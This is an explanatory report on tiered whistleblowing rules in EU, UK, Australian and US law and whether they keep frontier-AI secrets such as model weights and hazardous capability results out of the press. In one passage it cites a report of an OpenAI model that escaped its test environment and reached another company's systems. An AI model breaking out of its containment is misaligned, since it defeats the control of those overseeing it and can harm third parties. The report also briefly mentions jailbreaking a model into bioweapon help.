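# Tiered whistleblowing rules and whether they keep sensitive AI information out of public view

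## What tiered whistleblowing rules are meant to do

Whistleblowing means reporting illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices in one's own organisation to someone who may be able to act on them. *Whistleblowing and Freedom of Expression in Working Life* (Lewis, Trygstad and Vandekerckhove, 2026) takes this definition from 1980s research. It covers reports to any such recipient, including a manager or a newspaper, but legal protection often depends on who receives the report. A tiered regime is a law that sets stricter conditions for protection as a disclosure moves from the employer to an authority to the public.

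Governments adopt these rules to bring wrongdoing to light while limiting the harm to the person who reports it. Many supporters also expect that people with a good way to report internally will have little reason to go to the press, so secrets will stay confidential. Whether they are right matters a great deal for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because some of what their staff know could help an attacker.

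### The three tiers

The internal tier is the employer, reached through a line manager, the board or a hotline that the company pays an outside firm to run. The regulatory tier covers official bodies outside the organisation, such as a safety inspectorate or the police. UK law lists many of them by field and calls them prescribed persons. The public tier includes journalists, campaign groups and the general public.

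The terms for reporting channels differ between texts. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum standards of whistleblower protection for all member states, uses "external" for reports to an authority. The Parliament of Australia's *Internal, regulatory, and external reporting channels* reserves "external" for reports to the media, unions and non-governmental organisations. The Council of Europe's *Protection of Whistleblowers* (2014), a recommendation to that body's 47 member states, uses "disclosure" only for making information public.

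The three-part model owes much to Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethicist. According to the University of Greenwich's *Three-tiered whistle-blower protection*, he used it in 2010 to compare European laws and found that only the UK and Romania protected people who went to the media. A later study of 1,000 cases from a UK helpline found that people raised the same concern several times, starting inside their organisation and then going outside when nothing came of it. Moving to a recipient further from the employer's control is called escalation. The university wrote this account to claim credit in a research assessment, but the three channels appear in both the Council of Europe's text and the directive.

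The conditions for each tier vary by country. A J Brown, an Australian whistleblowing scholar, described a typical scheme to the Australian committee. The law would protect internal disclosures where they are safe and appropriate, and disclosures to a regulator if the internal route was unsafe or unsuitable, or had failed. It would protect disclosures to the media if neither the internal route nor the regulator was safe or available, if one of them had failed, or in an emergency. In remarks on openparliament.ca, a record of Canada's parliament, Brown gave a looser condition for the second tier, with automatic protection for anyone who goes to a regulator, whether or not they tried their employer first.

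Some regimes have no public tier. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, note that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, would protect people who report danger to officials or within their company, but not to the media. Campaigners waver on whether to add a public tier. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, advise against one in American law because it would be unprecedented there. In the same month, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, the non-profit that Koch runs, proposed one in its *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), which would protect going public where other reporting has failed or is futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious.

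One reason to start with the employer is speed. European Union legislators wanted information to quickly reach the people closest to a problem and best able to fix it. The Council of the European Union (2019), which represents the member governments, added that internal reporting helps prevent unjustified damage to reputations. Australia's Law Council opposed protection for media disclosures, telling an inquiry that journalists have no duty to keep what they receive confidential. The accountancy firm KPMG told the same inquiry that a company has more reason to act quickly on internal reports if it knows a wider disclosure may follow. If KPMG is right, closing the public tier could make internal reporting less effective.

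### Protected disclosures and leaks

At each tier, the law protects whistleblowers from retaliation. The EU directive's drafters wanted retaliation defined broadly, as any act or omission at work that causes the person detriment because of the report. The Council of Europe gives dismissal, demotion, punitive transfer, lower pay and harassment as examples. Workers need this protection because, unlike a passer-by who complains, they depend for their living on the organisation they are accusing.

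Most of this protection takes effect after an employer has retaliated. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that in the United States, the worker typically sues or complains to an agency, and may win money or their old job back. The outcome then depends largely on proof. In the European Union, the worker has to show that they made a report and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes that the report caused the detriment, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds. A worker who makes an honest mistake in the report keeps this protection, and their motive is irrelevant.

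A protected disclosure is one for which the law forbids retaliation. A leak is any release of confidential information without the holder's permission, so some leaks are also protected disclosures. In some countries, for example, the law will protect an engineer who gives a reporter internal test results after a regulator has failed to act on them for a year. Posting a model's source code out of spite is also a leak, but the law does not protect it.

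Whistleblower protection can depend on who receives the information. LawAI notes that the US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives workers immunity from suit and prosecution when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover sending the same information to a journalist.

### The containment claim

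The containment claim is that adequate internal and regulatory channels reduce public disclosure of sensitive information. European Union legislators wrote a version of it into the directive's preamble, which states that telling people what has happened to their report makes "unnecessary" public disclosures less likely. IZA World of Labor's *Promoting internal whistleblowing in organizations* tells employers that internal reports take the place of reports to regulators and the press. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) links clear reporting processes to protecting trade secrets and preventing the misuse of information.

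AI insiders have accepted much of this. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They agreed that staff should start with an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but claimed the freedom to go public until then. Saunders, a signatory who had worked at OpenAI, went further in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, arguing that employees should never have to use the public route if the other processes are fair and responsive.

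LawAI instead suggests that a government channel could ease companies' worries about secrets, especially if it were the only route the law protects. Saunders expects insiders to stop because the process has satisfied them, but an exclusive channel would also stop some who are dissatisfied, because they could lose their jobs by going further.

Saunders's version works only if the insider knows about the channel, trusts it and uses it. The recipient must then understand the concern and act on it. Finally, the insider must learn of the action and take the concern no further.

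People often don't know where they can report wrongdoing. In research presented to the Parliament of Australia committee, 94.7 per cent of public-sector organisations named an outside ombudsman, integrity agency or regulator as an available route, but only 44.7 per cent of private businesses did. Getting people to trust a channel is harder. Saunders imagines a company hotline that rings a single board member, who can tell who is calling and may bury anything embarrassing. Ganz and Koch would put the internal channel beyond the control of executives and the legal department. They also say the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the expectation that nothing will happen. Lewis and colleagues cite cross-national research in which only about half of the people who had seen or experienced wrongdoing reported it.

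A recipient who is willing to help may not understand the report. Ganz and Koch want authorities to have technical AI expertise or ready access to it, since an official who cannot understand a safety evaluation cannot judge a complaint about one. Expertise may not be enough either, because the company may have broken no law. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* describes an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether US law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand. Some recipients also do nothing, and the Council of Europe recalls disasters in which organisations ignored staff warnings that came early enough to avert the damage.

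Even a well-handled report can fail to resolve an insider's concern. The EU directive allows up to three months for feedback, or six for an authority in complex cases, which is a long wait for someone who believes the company will release a dangerous model next week. The insider may also disagree with the answer, even when fully informed.

Small weaknesses add up along such a chain. If each of the seven steps worked 90% of the time (an invented figure), independently of the others, fewer than half of all concerns would reach the end, since 0.9 to the seventh power is about 0.48. The rest would not all reach the press, because an insider who distrusts the hotline may well tell nobody.

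### The rival prediction

Reporting channels might also increase outside disclosure. The same EU legislators wrote that protecting whistleblowers gives them more legal certainty, which also encourages whistleblowing through the media. According to IZA World of Labor, some managers resist internal procedures because they worry that an internal report will be followed by a public one.

Training teaches staff what counts as wrongdoing and that they ought to report it. A report leaves a dated record, which a journalist can use as evidence if the company does nothing. Tiered law strengthens this effect because a worker often needs a failed earlier report to qualify for protection at the public tier.

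Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 employees notice a problem. Fifty report it and the company mishandles 40 per cent of the reports, which leaves 20 people with a grievance and a paper trail. A better channel then persuades 80 to report and cuts mishandling to 30 per cent, which leaves 24. The company has improved on both counts but has more potential sources for the press. The number would drop below 20 only if mishandling fell below 25 per cent. A channel therefore helps contain information only if the handling of reports improves faster than their number grows.

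Journalists' experience does not settle whether official channels keep information out of public view. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written by a reporter who had covered Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance, says that almost all whistleblowers had tried an official channel and failed before they approached the media or legislators. Lewis and colleagues report a similar pattern from research. It could mean that a working channel would have stopped these people from going further, or that the channel turned private unease into a documented complaint. Reporters also meet few of the people whom a channel satisfied, because those people have no reason to call.

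### What an AI insider might reveal

Hazardous capability information is information about a model's dangerous abilities that could help someone cause harm. LawAI imagines a safety test in which a model, after a little jailbreaking (coaxing it past its safeguards), gives extremely effective help with making bioweapons. LawAI warns that a law broad enough to protect publishing the prompts and answers from that test could help bad actors or foreign powers replicate the capability.

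Security information covers how a company protects its code, systems and model weights, and any weaknesses in that protection. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them effectively has the model. Bullock and Arnold note that the congressional bill would protect reports of vulnerabilities that could let outsiders steal the weights.

Much of what companies keep confidential would not be dangerous if made public. In 2024, leaked documents revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. The company apologised. The leak embarrassed OpenAI but gave nobody the means to cause harm, and keeping such misconduct secret would have benefited hardly anyone but the company.

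Trade-secret law protects information that has economic value because it is secret, so it does not follow these lines. An efficient training method may be very valuable even if disclosing it would endanger only market share, while a working jailbreak may do real harm despite having little commercial value.

One event can also involve several kinds of information. In a hypothetical case from Bullock and Arnold, a company learns that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, adds weak safeguards and misreports the test results. An employee could reveal that the published results are false without disclosing any attack plans.

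People can often report a concern without revealing the dangerous details, and several schemes rely on this. Australia's public-sector law protects a public disclosure only if it contains no more than is reasonably necessary to identify the wrongdoing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that whistleblowers under a future treaty could give inspectors high-level descriptions of violations, but could not hand over models, data or code except through secure technology. Microsoft, in a safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), promises to publish information on its models' capabilities and risk levels while taking care to minimise the hazards of doing so. Insiders who are unsure what they have seen can use AIWI's *Third Opinion* to ask experts anonymous questions without revealing confidential information.

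One drawback of this separation is that a warning without evidence is easy to deny. Saunders would address this with a credible independent body, which could announce that it has received several confidential concerns and thinks a company is acting irresponsibly on a given issue. The body would still need the details to reach that view. Security information is the hardest to separate, because even saying publicly that a company guards its weights badly helps thieves choose a target.

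### Contained or silenced

A fall in leaks from AI companies could mean that the companies have fixed the problems people used to leak about, but it could equally mean that staff have stopped speaking up. The Council of Europe describes organisations that, when they are at fault, focus on stopping the individual from taking the matter further. LawAI points out that confidentiality agreements can have that effect even where a court would refuse to enforce them. IZA World of Labor cites evidence that even explicit promises of protection in hotline policies may remind employees of the danger and make them less willing to report.

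The Moss Review, an official review of Australia's public-sector whistleblowing law, could not judge whether the public tier worked because there had been too few attempts to use it. It also heard complaints that the criteria for emergency disclosures were confusing. A parliamentary committee suspected that the law's complexity was discouraging disclosures, which would leave later reviews with less of the data they need.

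Other numbers help to tell the two cases apart. Ganz and Koch want authorities to publish how many reports they receive, what came of them and how long they took, and Koch has pressed AI companies for similar figures on their internal channels. Fewer leaks alongside more reports and more problems fixed would suggest containment. Fewer leaks and no reports could mean that little is going wrong, that staff are afraid to report, or that they have never heard of the channel. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a survey that asks employees what they saw and whom, if anyone, they told.

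## When EU, UK and Australian law protects going public

The EU, the UK and Australia all protect some workers who take a concern about their company to the press. Their laws differ on what report the worker must make first, how long she must wait for an answer, and how much she may then reveal. As a result, an engineer who talks to a journalist after her warning goes unanswered may have a good claim to protection under UK law but none under Australian law.

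### The EU directive

The European Union's directive applies to breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, public health and the security of network and information systems. A breach can be an act that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the rules. Workers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and falls within these areas. They can report reasonable suspicions, as well as breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to.

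A worker with such information may report it to either the employer or an authority. Under Article 7, governments must encourage workers to report internally first where the company can deal with the problem effectively and the worker sees no risk of retaliation. But a worker who goes straight to an authority, as Article 10 allows, has the same protection.

Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. If a company doesn't acknowledge the report, the three months start when the seven days run out, so ignoring a report doesn't postpone the deadline. An authority must also acknowledge a report within seven days, and must give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Feedback explains what the recipient has done or plans to do, and why, so it can arrive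 long before anyone fixes the problem.

Under the ordinary route in Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive, a worker who goes public is protected only if they first reported to an authority, with or without trying the employer beforehand, and no appropriate action was taken within the time limit. Reporting only to the employer does not qualify on this route, even if the employer never responds.

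The directive doesn't define "appropriate action", but its definition of follow-up includes closing the procedure. An authority could therefore make a few enquiries, close the file and tell the worker so within three months. If the worker disagrees and calls a newspaper, a court may have to decide whether closing the file was appropriate, and the worker would learn the answer only after the employer had retaliated.

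A worker can go public without reporting first if they have reasonable grounds to believe either of two things. The first is that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. The second is that going to an authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing, for example because officials may be colluding with the wrongdoer or someone may destroy the evidence.

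These rules are a minimum, so governments may offer stronger protection. Article 15 does not apply where a country's rules on freedom of expression separately protect people who go directly to the press.

A worker who meets the conditions is protected from being fired. Article 21 also removes liability for breaking a confidentiality rule and lets the worker seek dismissal of lawsuits over defamation, copyright or trade secrets. Workers cannot sign these rights away by contract. But the worker must have had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. If an engineer proves a breach with one test report but also posts the model's source code, ordinary law still applies to the code. It also applies to how the engineer got the report if that was itself a crime, such as breaking into a colleague's account.

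Under the directive, authorities may use or disclose the trade secrets they receive only as far as proper follow-up requires, but journalists face no such limit. National rules on classified information still apply in full.

### The UK's test of reasonableness

In the UK, the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* added whistleblowing rules to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. Section 43B of the 1996 Act covers information a worker reveals if the worker reasonably believes it to be in the public interest and to show certain kinds of wrongdoing, including crime, breach of any legal obligation, danger to health or safety, damage to the environment, and attempts to hide any of these.

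The UK's list is in some ways broader than the EU's. A danger to someone's health counts even if nobody has broken a law. The wrongdoing can also happen abroad, so an employee in London could report on a data centre in Texas. But a disclosure does not qualify if the worker commits an offence by making it.

The next sections set the conditions for each recipient.

| Section | Recipient | What the worker needs, beyond section 43B |
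|---|---|---|
| 43C | The employer, or someone else responsible for the problem | Nothing more |
| 43D | A lawyer | To be seeking legal advice |
| 43E | A government minister | To work for a person or body that ministers appoint |
| 43F | A prescribed person | A reasonable belief that the matter is in that body's field and that the allegations are substantially true |
| 43G | Anyone else, including a journalist | A reasonable belief in substantial truth, no aim of personal gain, one of three grounds, and a reasonable decision to disclose |
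| 43H | Anyone else, including a journalist | The same, except that an exceptionally serious failure replaces the three grounds |

In the UK, a report to an outside hotline counts as a report to the employer if the employer has authorised staff to use it. Workers can go to a prescribed person without trying the employer first. In 2013 Parliament removed good faith as a condition of protection and required workers to believe that the disclosure is in the public interest.

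Section 43G sets out three alternative grounds for going outside the other channels. The first is that the worker reasonably expects the employer to retaliate if they report to it or to a prescribed person. The second is that they reasonably expect the employer to hide or destroy the evidence, but this counts only where no prescribed person covers the matter. The third is that they have already reported substantially the same information to either the employer or a prescribed person, and there is no minimum wait after that report.

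The main uncertainty is whether the decision to disclose was reasonable. A tribunal must consider who received the information, how serious the failure was, whether it was continuing or likely to happen in future, and whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to someone else, such as a customer. If the worker had reported before, the tribunal also considers what the recipient of that report did, or should reasonably have done, in response. If that report went to the employer, the tribunal also considers whether the worker followed the company's procedure.

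Section 43H covers "exceptionally serious" cases, a term the Act does not define. The worker does not need to have told anyone beforehand or to fear retaliation, but going public must still be reasonable, and the tribunal pays particular attention to whom the worker told. Under section 43J, a confidentiality agreement has no force if it would prevent a protected disclosure, whichever section protects it.

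Few whistleblowing cases involve disclosures to the press. In a preliminary ruling, the Employment Tribunal (2023) observed that the worker had told the employer in the vast majority of its whistleblowing cases. *Blowing the whistle to the media*, a guide by the law firm Linklaters, explains that tribunals expect workers to go no further than the person who can act immediately, unless special circumstances justify it.

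The 2023 ruling concerned Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office civil servant who had gone straight to the media. She gave the BBC an anonymous interview about the government's handling of the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. According to The Independent, a BBC journalist then exposed her by tweeting images that showed her email address. She lost her security clearance and then her job. The BBC's *Kabul evacuation whistleblower wins unfair dismissal case* reports that her employer argued it had to dismiss her because it had no suitable role for someone without clearance.

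In February 2025 the tribunal found that the department had dismissed Stewart unfairly. Markson (2025), in *Ex-FCDO official wins 'landmark' whistleblowing case*, called it the first case of its kind. A colleague who had already raised similar concerns inside the department had resigned, under pressure as Stewart understood it, while ministers publicly denied what he had said. The tribunal thought she could reasonably expect her own concerns to be received just as poorly, and that it was reasonable to go to the public broadcaster. It upheld her complaint about losing her clearance but rejected her complaint about her suspension and her claim that the dismissal was automatically unfair.

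Stewart's case is a limited guide for an AI engineer. The allegations she supported were already public, which made it easier to justify repeating them, while an engineer might reveal a weakness that no outsider knows about. Other tribunals can also decide differently. Stewart won, but the ruling came more than three years after the BBC revealed her identity, and she said she had lost her career by speaking out.

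### Australia's 90-day wait

Section 1317AAD of Australia's *Corporations Act 2001*, which covers public disclosure, is much more prescriptive. The worker must first make a protected report to a regulator, such as the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which supervises companies. A report to the employer does not count. At least 90 days must then pass, and the worker must have no reasonable grounds to believe that anyone is acting or has acted on the report. The worker must also have reasonable grounds to believe that a further disclosure would be in the public interest.

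Once the 90 days are over, the worker must write to the same regulator, identify the earlier report and state that they intend to make a public interest disclosure. This gives the regulator a last chance to act, but the Act doesn't require any gap between the notice and the disclosure, so a worker could send the notice and call a reporter on the same day.

A regulator that has started work can block this route, even if the work is slow. In the EU, the route depends on whether an authority took appropriate action in time. In Australia, a letter confirming that an investigation is under way might end the worker's right to go to the press by giving them reasonable grounds to believe that someone is taking action.

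The Act also limits who may receive the disclosure. The worker can tell a member of a federal, state or territory parliament, or a professional journalist at a newspaper, magazine, broadcaster or comparable commercial online service. The Act does not protect posts on the worker's own social media or reports sent to a campaign group.

The emergency route removes the 90-day wait. It applies when the worker has reasonable grounds to believe there is substantial and imminent danger to people's health or safety or to the natural environment. The worker must still have reported to a regulator and given written notice, so this route is slower than the EU's emergency route, which requires neither.

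On both routes, the worker may tell the journalist or politician only as much as is needed to convey the danger in an emergency, or the misconduct or improper state of affairs in other cases. EU law has a similar limit, but it depends on what the worker reasonably believed to be necessary. The UK Act has no explicit limit of this kind, but a tribunal could treat unnecessary detail as a reason to find the disclosure unreasonable.

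### How the Strasbourg court weighs a leak

The European Convention on Human Rights also binds the UK and all EU countries, and Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights applies Article 10 to whistleblowers by weighing the circumstances of each case, an approach that dates from *Guja v. Moldova* (2008).

Iacob Guja lost his job at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office after giving the press evidence of apparent government interference in criminal justice, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case-Law Information Note No 105* (2008). The court ruled unanimously that the dismissal violated Article 10. It awarded him 10,000 euros in damages, plus costs, according to its press release, *Grand Chamber Judgment Guja v. Moldova* (2008).

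The court set out six factors: whether the whistleblower had another channel, how much the public interest required the disclosure, whether the information was authentic, how much the disclosure harmed the employer, whether the whistleblower acted in good faith, and how severe the punishment was. It said whistleblowers should normally go first to a superior or another competent body, and to the public only as a last resort, when the alternatives are clearly impracticable. The court later relaxed this order for cases where the internal channel does not work or the whistleblower risks retaliation.

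The court revised the test in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accountancy firm PwC, had given a journalist 14 tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters. Someone else had already exposed PwC's tax work for such clients. PwC dismissed Halet, and the Luxembourg courts fined him 1,000 euros, according to *ECtHR* in the European law journal eucrim. The courts reasoned that the documents revealed nothing essential and new that could outweigh the harm to PwC. A smaller panel of Strasbourg judges agreed by five votes to two in 2021. The Grand Chamber reversed that decision by twelve votes to five, according to the Finnish Bar Association's *EIT:n suuri jaosto* (2023).

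Because PwC's tax arrangements were legal in Luxembourg and part of its normal business, the court saw no point in requiring Halet to complain to managers first, and accepted that he could go directly to the media. This could matter to AI workers, because some practices that worry them may also be legal and central to their company's business. The EU directive would not help them unless the practice broke an EU rule in one of the listed areas or defeated the rule's purpose.

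The judges also ranked types of public interest. Illegal conduct weighs most, followed by legal but reprehensible conduct, and then by matters that merely provoke serious public debate. An AI worker who reveals a legal but controversial research programme would therefore have a weaker case than one who reveals falsified safety tests.

*Halet* also broadened the court's assessment of harm from the damage to the employer to all the harmful effects of a disclosure, including those on third parties and on public interests such as protected secrets. This could be decisive for hazardous capability information, because the danger of publishing a model's bioweapon instructions would count heavily against protecting the whistleblower, even if the company deserved the damage to its reputation.

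The directive has no separate step for weighing harm. In the *Halet* proceedings, the Luxembourg government argued that the directive takes harm into account through its conditions instead. If an engineer meets Article 15 and reasonably believes that each detail is necessary, the directive does not require a court to weigh the breach against the damage the details might do. The necessity test is then the main safeguard against dangerous information reaching the press. It may work poorly when the most convincing evidence is also the most dangerous.

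Unlike the directive, the court also considers motive: a personal grievance or the hope of gain weakens the case.

### An engineer with an unanswered report

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company finds that hundreds of staff and contractors can copy its model weights without anyone noticing. She reports this in writing through the company's internal channel. Four months later she has heard nothing, has told nobody else, and wants to speak to a newspaper.

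If she works in the EU, she first has to connect the weak security to a breach of EU law in a listed area. Network security is one such area, and a company's duties under the EU AI Act might also provide a basis. Her company has missed its deadline of seven days plus three months, which passed about three weeks ago. On the ordinary route, she still isn't protected if she goes to the newspaper now, because she has not reported to an authority. If she reports to one today, she may have to wait another three months, or six in a justified case, before she can speak to the newspaper with protection. That would be seven to ten months after her first report. If she had gone to the authority at the start, she could have been free to speak after three to six months.

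She might use the emergency exception instead. Nobody can recall stolen weights once copies spread, so she has a good argument that the breach risks irreversible damage. The company would reply that her concern is hypothetical, since no one has stolen anything. Her case would be much stronger if she had seen signs of an attempted intrusion.

In the UK, her internal report already gives her one of the grounds in section 43G. She would need to reasonably believe that the poor security shows, for example, a breach of a legal obligation or a likely danger to people's safety. The tribunal would decide whether going to the newspaper was reasonable. In her favour, the problem is serious and continuing, and the company has had four months to respond. Against her, she has not tried a regulator, and the story might breach confidences that the company owes to its customers. The tribunal could also consider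 the risk that publicity would attract thieves, which the Act does not mention, because the Act's list of factors is open-ended. She would probably do better with an experienced reporter who agrees to leave out the technical details than with a post on a public forum.

In Australia, the four months she has already waited would not count. She would have to show that the weak security amounts to misconduct or an improper state of affairs, report it to a regulator, wait 90 days and give written notice. Like the EU engineer, she could speak to a journalist about seven months after she first raised the problem, if the regulator had not begun to act. The emergency route would be faster, but it requires an imminent danger to health, safety or the environment, and stolen weights might cause such harm only months later, when someone misuses them.

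All three laws put a whistleblower in an awkward position when a model's weights are poorly secured. The easier the weights are to steal, the stronger her case for going public at once, but the more a newspaper story would help a thief. Limits on technical detail reduce that risk but don't remove it. A regulator could order repairs without publishing anything. Australian and EU law push her towards a regulator, while UK law leaves a tribunal to decide afterwards whether she should have gone to one.

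The push works only if she cares about legal protection. If she sends the newspaper an anonymous message and hopes that nobody traces it, the 90 days would not delay her. Under the EU directive, someone who goes public anonymously and is later identified is protected only if they met the conditions of Article 15.

### Reviews in 2025 and 2026

All three systems are now under official review. Every EU member state has a law implementing the directive, but the Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026), a campaigners' tracker, rated none of the 27 as fully compliant in April 2026. The European Commission had taken governments to court over delays, but had not taken enforcement action over flaws in the laws themselves.

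There is little official evidence on how the directive works in practice. The Commission's 2024 report did not cover this because the national laws were too new, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. A fuller evaluation was due by 17 December 2025, but it began only in August 2025, with a public questionnaire open until 22 April 2026, according to Nowers and Terracol's *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (2026). The Whistleblowing International Network examined three reports from early 2026 in *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* and concluded that the directive had raised the minimum level of protection but had not achieved what people had hoped for.

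NEIWA (2026), a network of European whistleblowing authorities, asked the Commission to extend the directive beyond its listed areas of EU law. The engineer would then no longer have to work out which listed rule her company had broken. Many organisations told the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, that overly strict confidentiality rules could undermine public scrutiny (EESC, *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*). Ireland is reviewing how its own law works and plans to ask whistleblowers for their views, Loughlin (2026) reported in November in *Whistleblowers to be asked to share their views*.

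The UK government opened a consultation on 12 October 2026, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026), which closes on 8 January 2027. It asks how the rules in the Employment Rights Act are working and how to reform them, and proposes rewards for people who report economic crime to the Serious Fraud Office. Tribunal claims by whistleblowers have risen sharply. The experts in Hodge's *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports* (2026) could not tell whether the cause was better reporting channels, worse corporate governance, or AI tools that make it quicker to draft a complaint.

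Australia's Treasury is reviewing the rules for corporate and tax whistleblowers. *Complexity of frameworks creating challenges for whistleblowers, says Law Council* (Brownlee, 2026) reports that the Law Council wants a "no wrong door" approach for wrongdoing that falls under several regulators. This would spare the engineer a serious risk if a report to the wrong regulator still started the 90 days, because it is far from obvious which Australian regulator is responsible for the security of model weights. *Whistleblower protections need 'rethink' with greater incentives, support* (Tse, 2026) reports that an accounting body has asked for a single whistleblowing authority and larger incentives. ASIC has also planned to compare companies' internal whistleblower programmes and check that they comply with the Corporations Act, according to the law firm JWS's *Above Board Spring 2025* (2025).

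The statistics collected under these laws will not settle whether tiered rules keep sensitive AI information out of public view. EU governments must send the Commission yearly figures on reports to authorities, the investigations that follow and the money recovered, if they hold such figures centrally. They do not have to count internal reports or disclosures to the press. UK ministers can require prescribed persons to publish annual reports on the disclosures they receive, but these also leave out internal reports and disclosures to the press. If reports to regulators doubled, neither set of figures would show whether leaks to newspapers had changed.

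## When national security law closes the public route

No US law protects an intelligence officer who gives classified information to a journalist, even if the wrongdoing is serious and officials have ignored it. The officer can instead go to an inspector general, a watchdog inside the government, and then to the two congressional intelligence committees. Most of what AI companies keep confidential is not classified, so these rules seldom apply to it. But they have been in force since 1998 and give some idea of what happens when a tiered regime has no public tier.

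### From the employee to Congress

Congress set up this route through the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 to encourage staff to report wrongdoing to it "while safeguarding the classified information involved". DeVine (2024) writes in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, a history from Congress's research service, that staff who trust the process are arguably more likely to follow it, while those who don't may keep quiet or take classified information elsewhere.

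The Act covers "urgent concerns", which are serious or flagrant problems, abuses or breaches of law in an intelligence activity; lies to Congress about such an activity; and reprisals against people who report an urgent concern. Differences of opinion about public policy do not count. Both employees and contractors can use the procedure. Staff at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, can report to the Defense Department's inspector general, and FBI staff can report to the Justice Department's. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community also covers all 18 intelligence agencies.

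The deadlines below come from the current statute, which PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* reprints.

| Step | Deadline | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The employee gives an inspector general a written complaint | None, but a deputy who receives it must pass it on within 7 days | The employee doesn't know or trust the office |
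| The inspector general decides whether the complaint appears credible | 14 days after the employee confirms that they intend to tell Congress | The inspector general finds it not credible, or not an urgent concern |
| The agency head forwards it to the intelligence committees, with any comments | 7 days after receiving it | The agency head holds on to it |
| If the inspector general did not find it credible or passed it on inaccurately, the employee contacts the committees directly | None | The agency head doesn't tell the employee how to do so securely |
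| The committees decide what to do | None | The committees drop it |

If the process works as intended, Congress has the complaint 21 days after the employee confirms that they want it sent there. The inspector general must tell the employee about each action within three days. Until December 2024, the 14 days ran from the day the complaint arrived. They now run from the employee's confirmation, so they may never start if the employee doesn't know to confirm.

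Agency heads have the most power to stop a complaint, because the statute bars courts from reviewing what they do under this procedure. Agency heads who decide they have a conflict of interest can return the complaint to the inspector general, who then sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, the official who coordinates all the agencies. But agency heads make that decision themselves, and sending the complaint to the Director doesn't help if it is about the Director. DeVine notes that the Director can also halt an investigation by the intelligence community's inspector general to protect vital national security interests. The Director must then explain why to the committees within seven days.

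An employee with an unhelpful inspector general might try the direct route in the fourth row of the table, but must first notify the agency head, then obtain and follow the agency head's directions on security. These directions exist to keep secrets safe, and the statute sets no deadline for giving them. While waiting, the employee may tell committee members and their staff that a complaint exists and when it was filed, but not what is in it.

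### Protection from reprisals

The 1998 Act gave staff a way to reach Congress but didn't forbid their agencies from punishing them for using it. A 2010 law banned reprisals for complaints to the new intelligence community inspector general. In October 2012 President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 19, the first detailed set of protections for intelligence whistleblowers. It covered reports to supervisors, agency heads, inspectors general and the Director, and banned retaliation through personnel decisions or security clearances, which intelligence officers need to do their jobs.

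Congress put these protections into statute in 2014 and added the intelligence committees and their members to the list of recipients. It gave contractors specific protection from reprisals in January 2018, almost twenty years after it had opened the procedure to them.

Enforcement is weak. Under the directive, an inspector general who finds a reprisal can only recommend a remedy, which the agency head must consider but may reject. The employee can then ask the intelligence community's inspector general to convene and lead an outside panel, but the inspector general can decline. A panel has 180 days to review the case, and the agency can reject its recommendation too. The 2014 law gives no right to sue over a clearance. An agency also escapes liability if it shows that it would probably have made the same decision without the disclosure.

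None of these laws protects a disclosure of classified information to the press. DeVine lists the media and foreign governments as recipients outside the protections. A leaker can also face prosecution under the Espionage Act of 1917, which has no public-interest exception.

Other federal employees do have a public tier. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which excludes the intelligence agencies, protects disclosures of wrongdoing to journalists unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, relied on this protection after telling a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to take marshals off some long flights during a hijacking alert. The government had marked such information as sensitive under a regulation, but the Supreme Court ruled for MacLean in 2015 because a regulation could not remove the Act's protection. MacLean's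 information might have been as useful to a terrorist as many classified documents, so protection depended more on the information's legal status than on the danger of publishing it.

### The Ukraine complaint

On 12 August 2019, an intelligence officer filed the best-known urgent concern with Michael Atkinson, then the intelligence community's inspector general. The officer alleged that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. Atkinson found the complaint urgent and credible within the 14 days allowed and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence.

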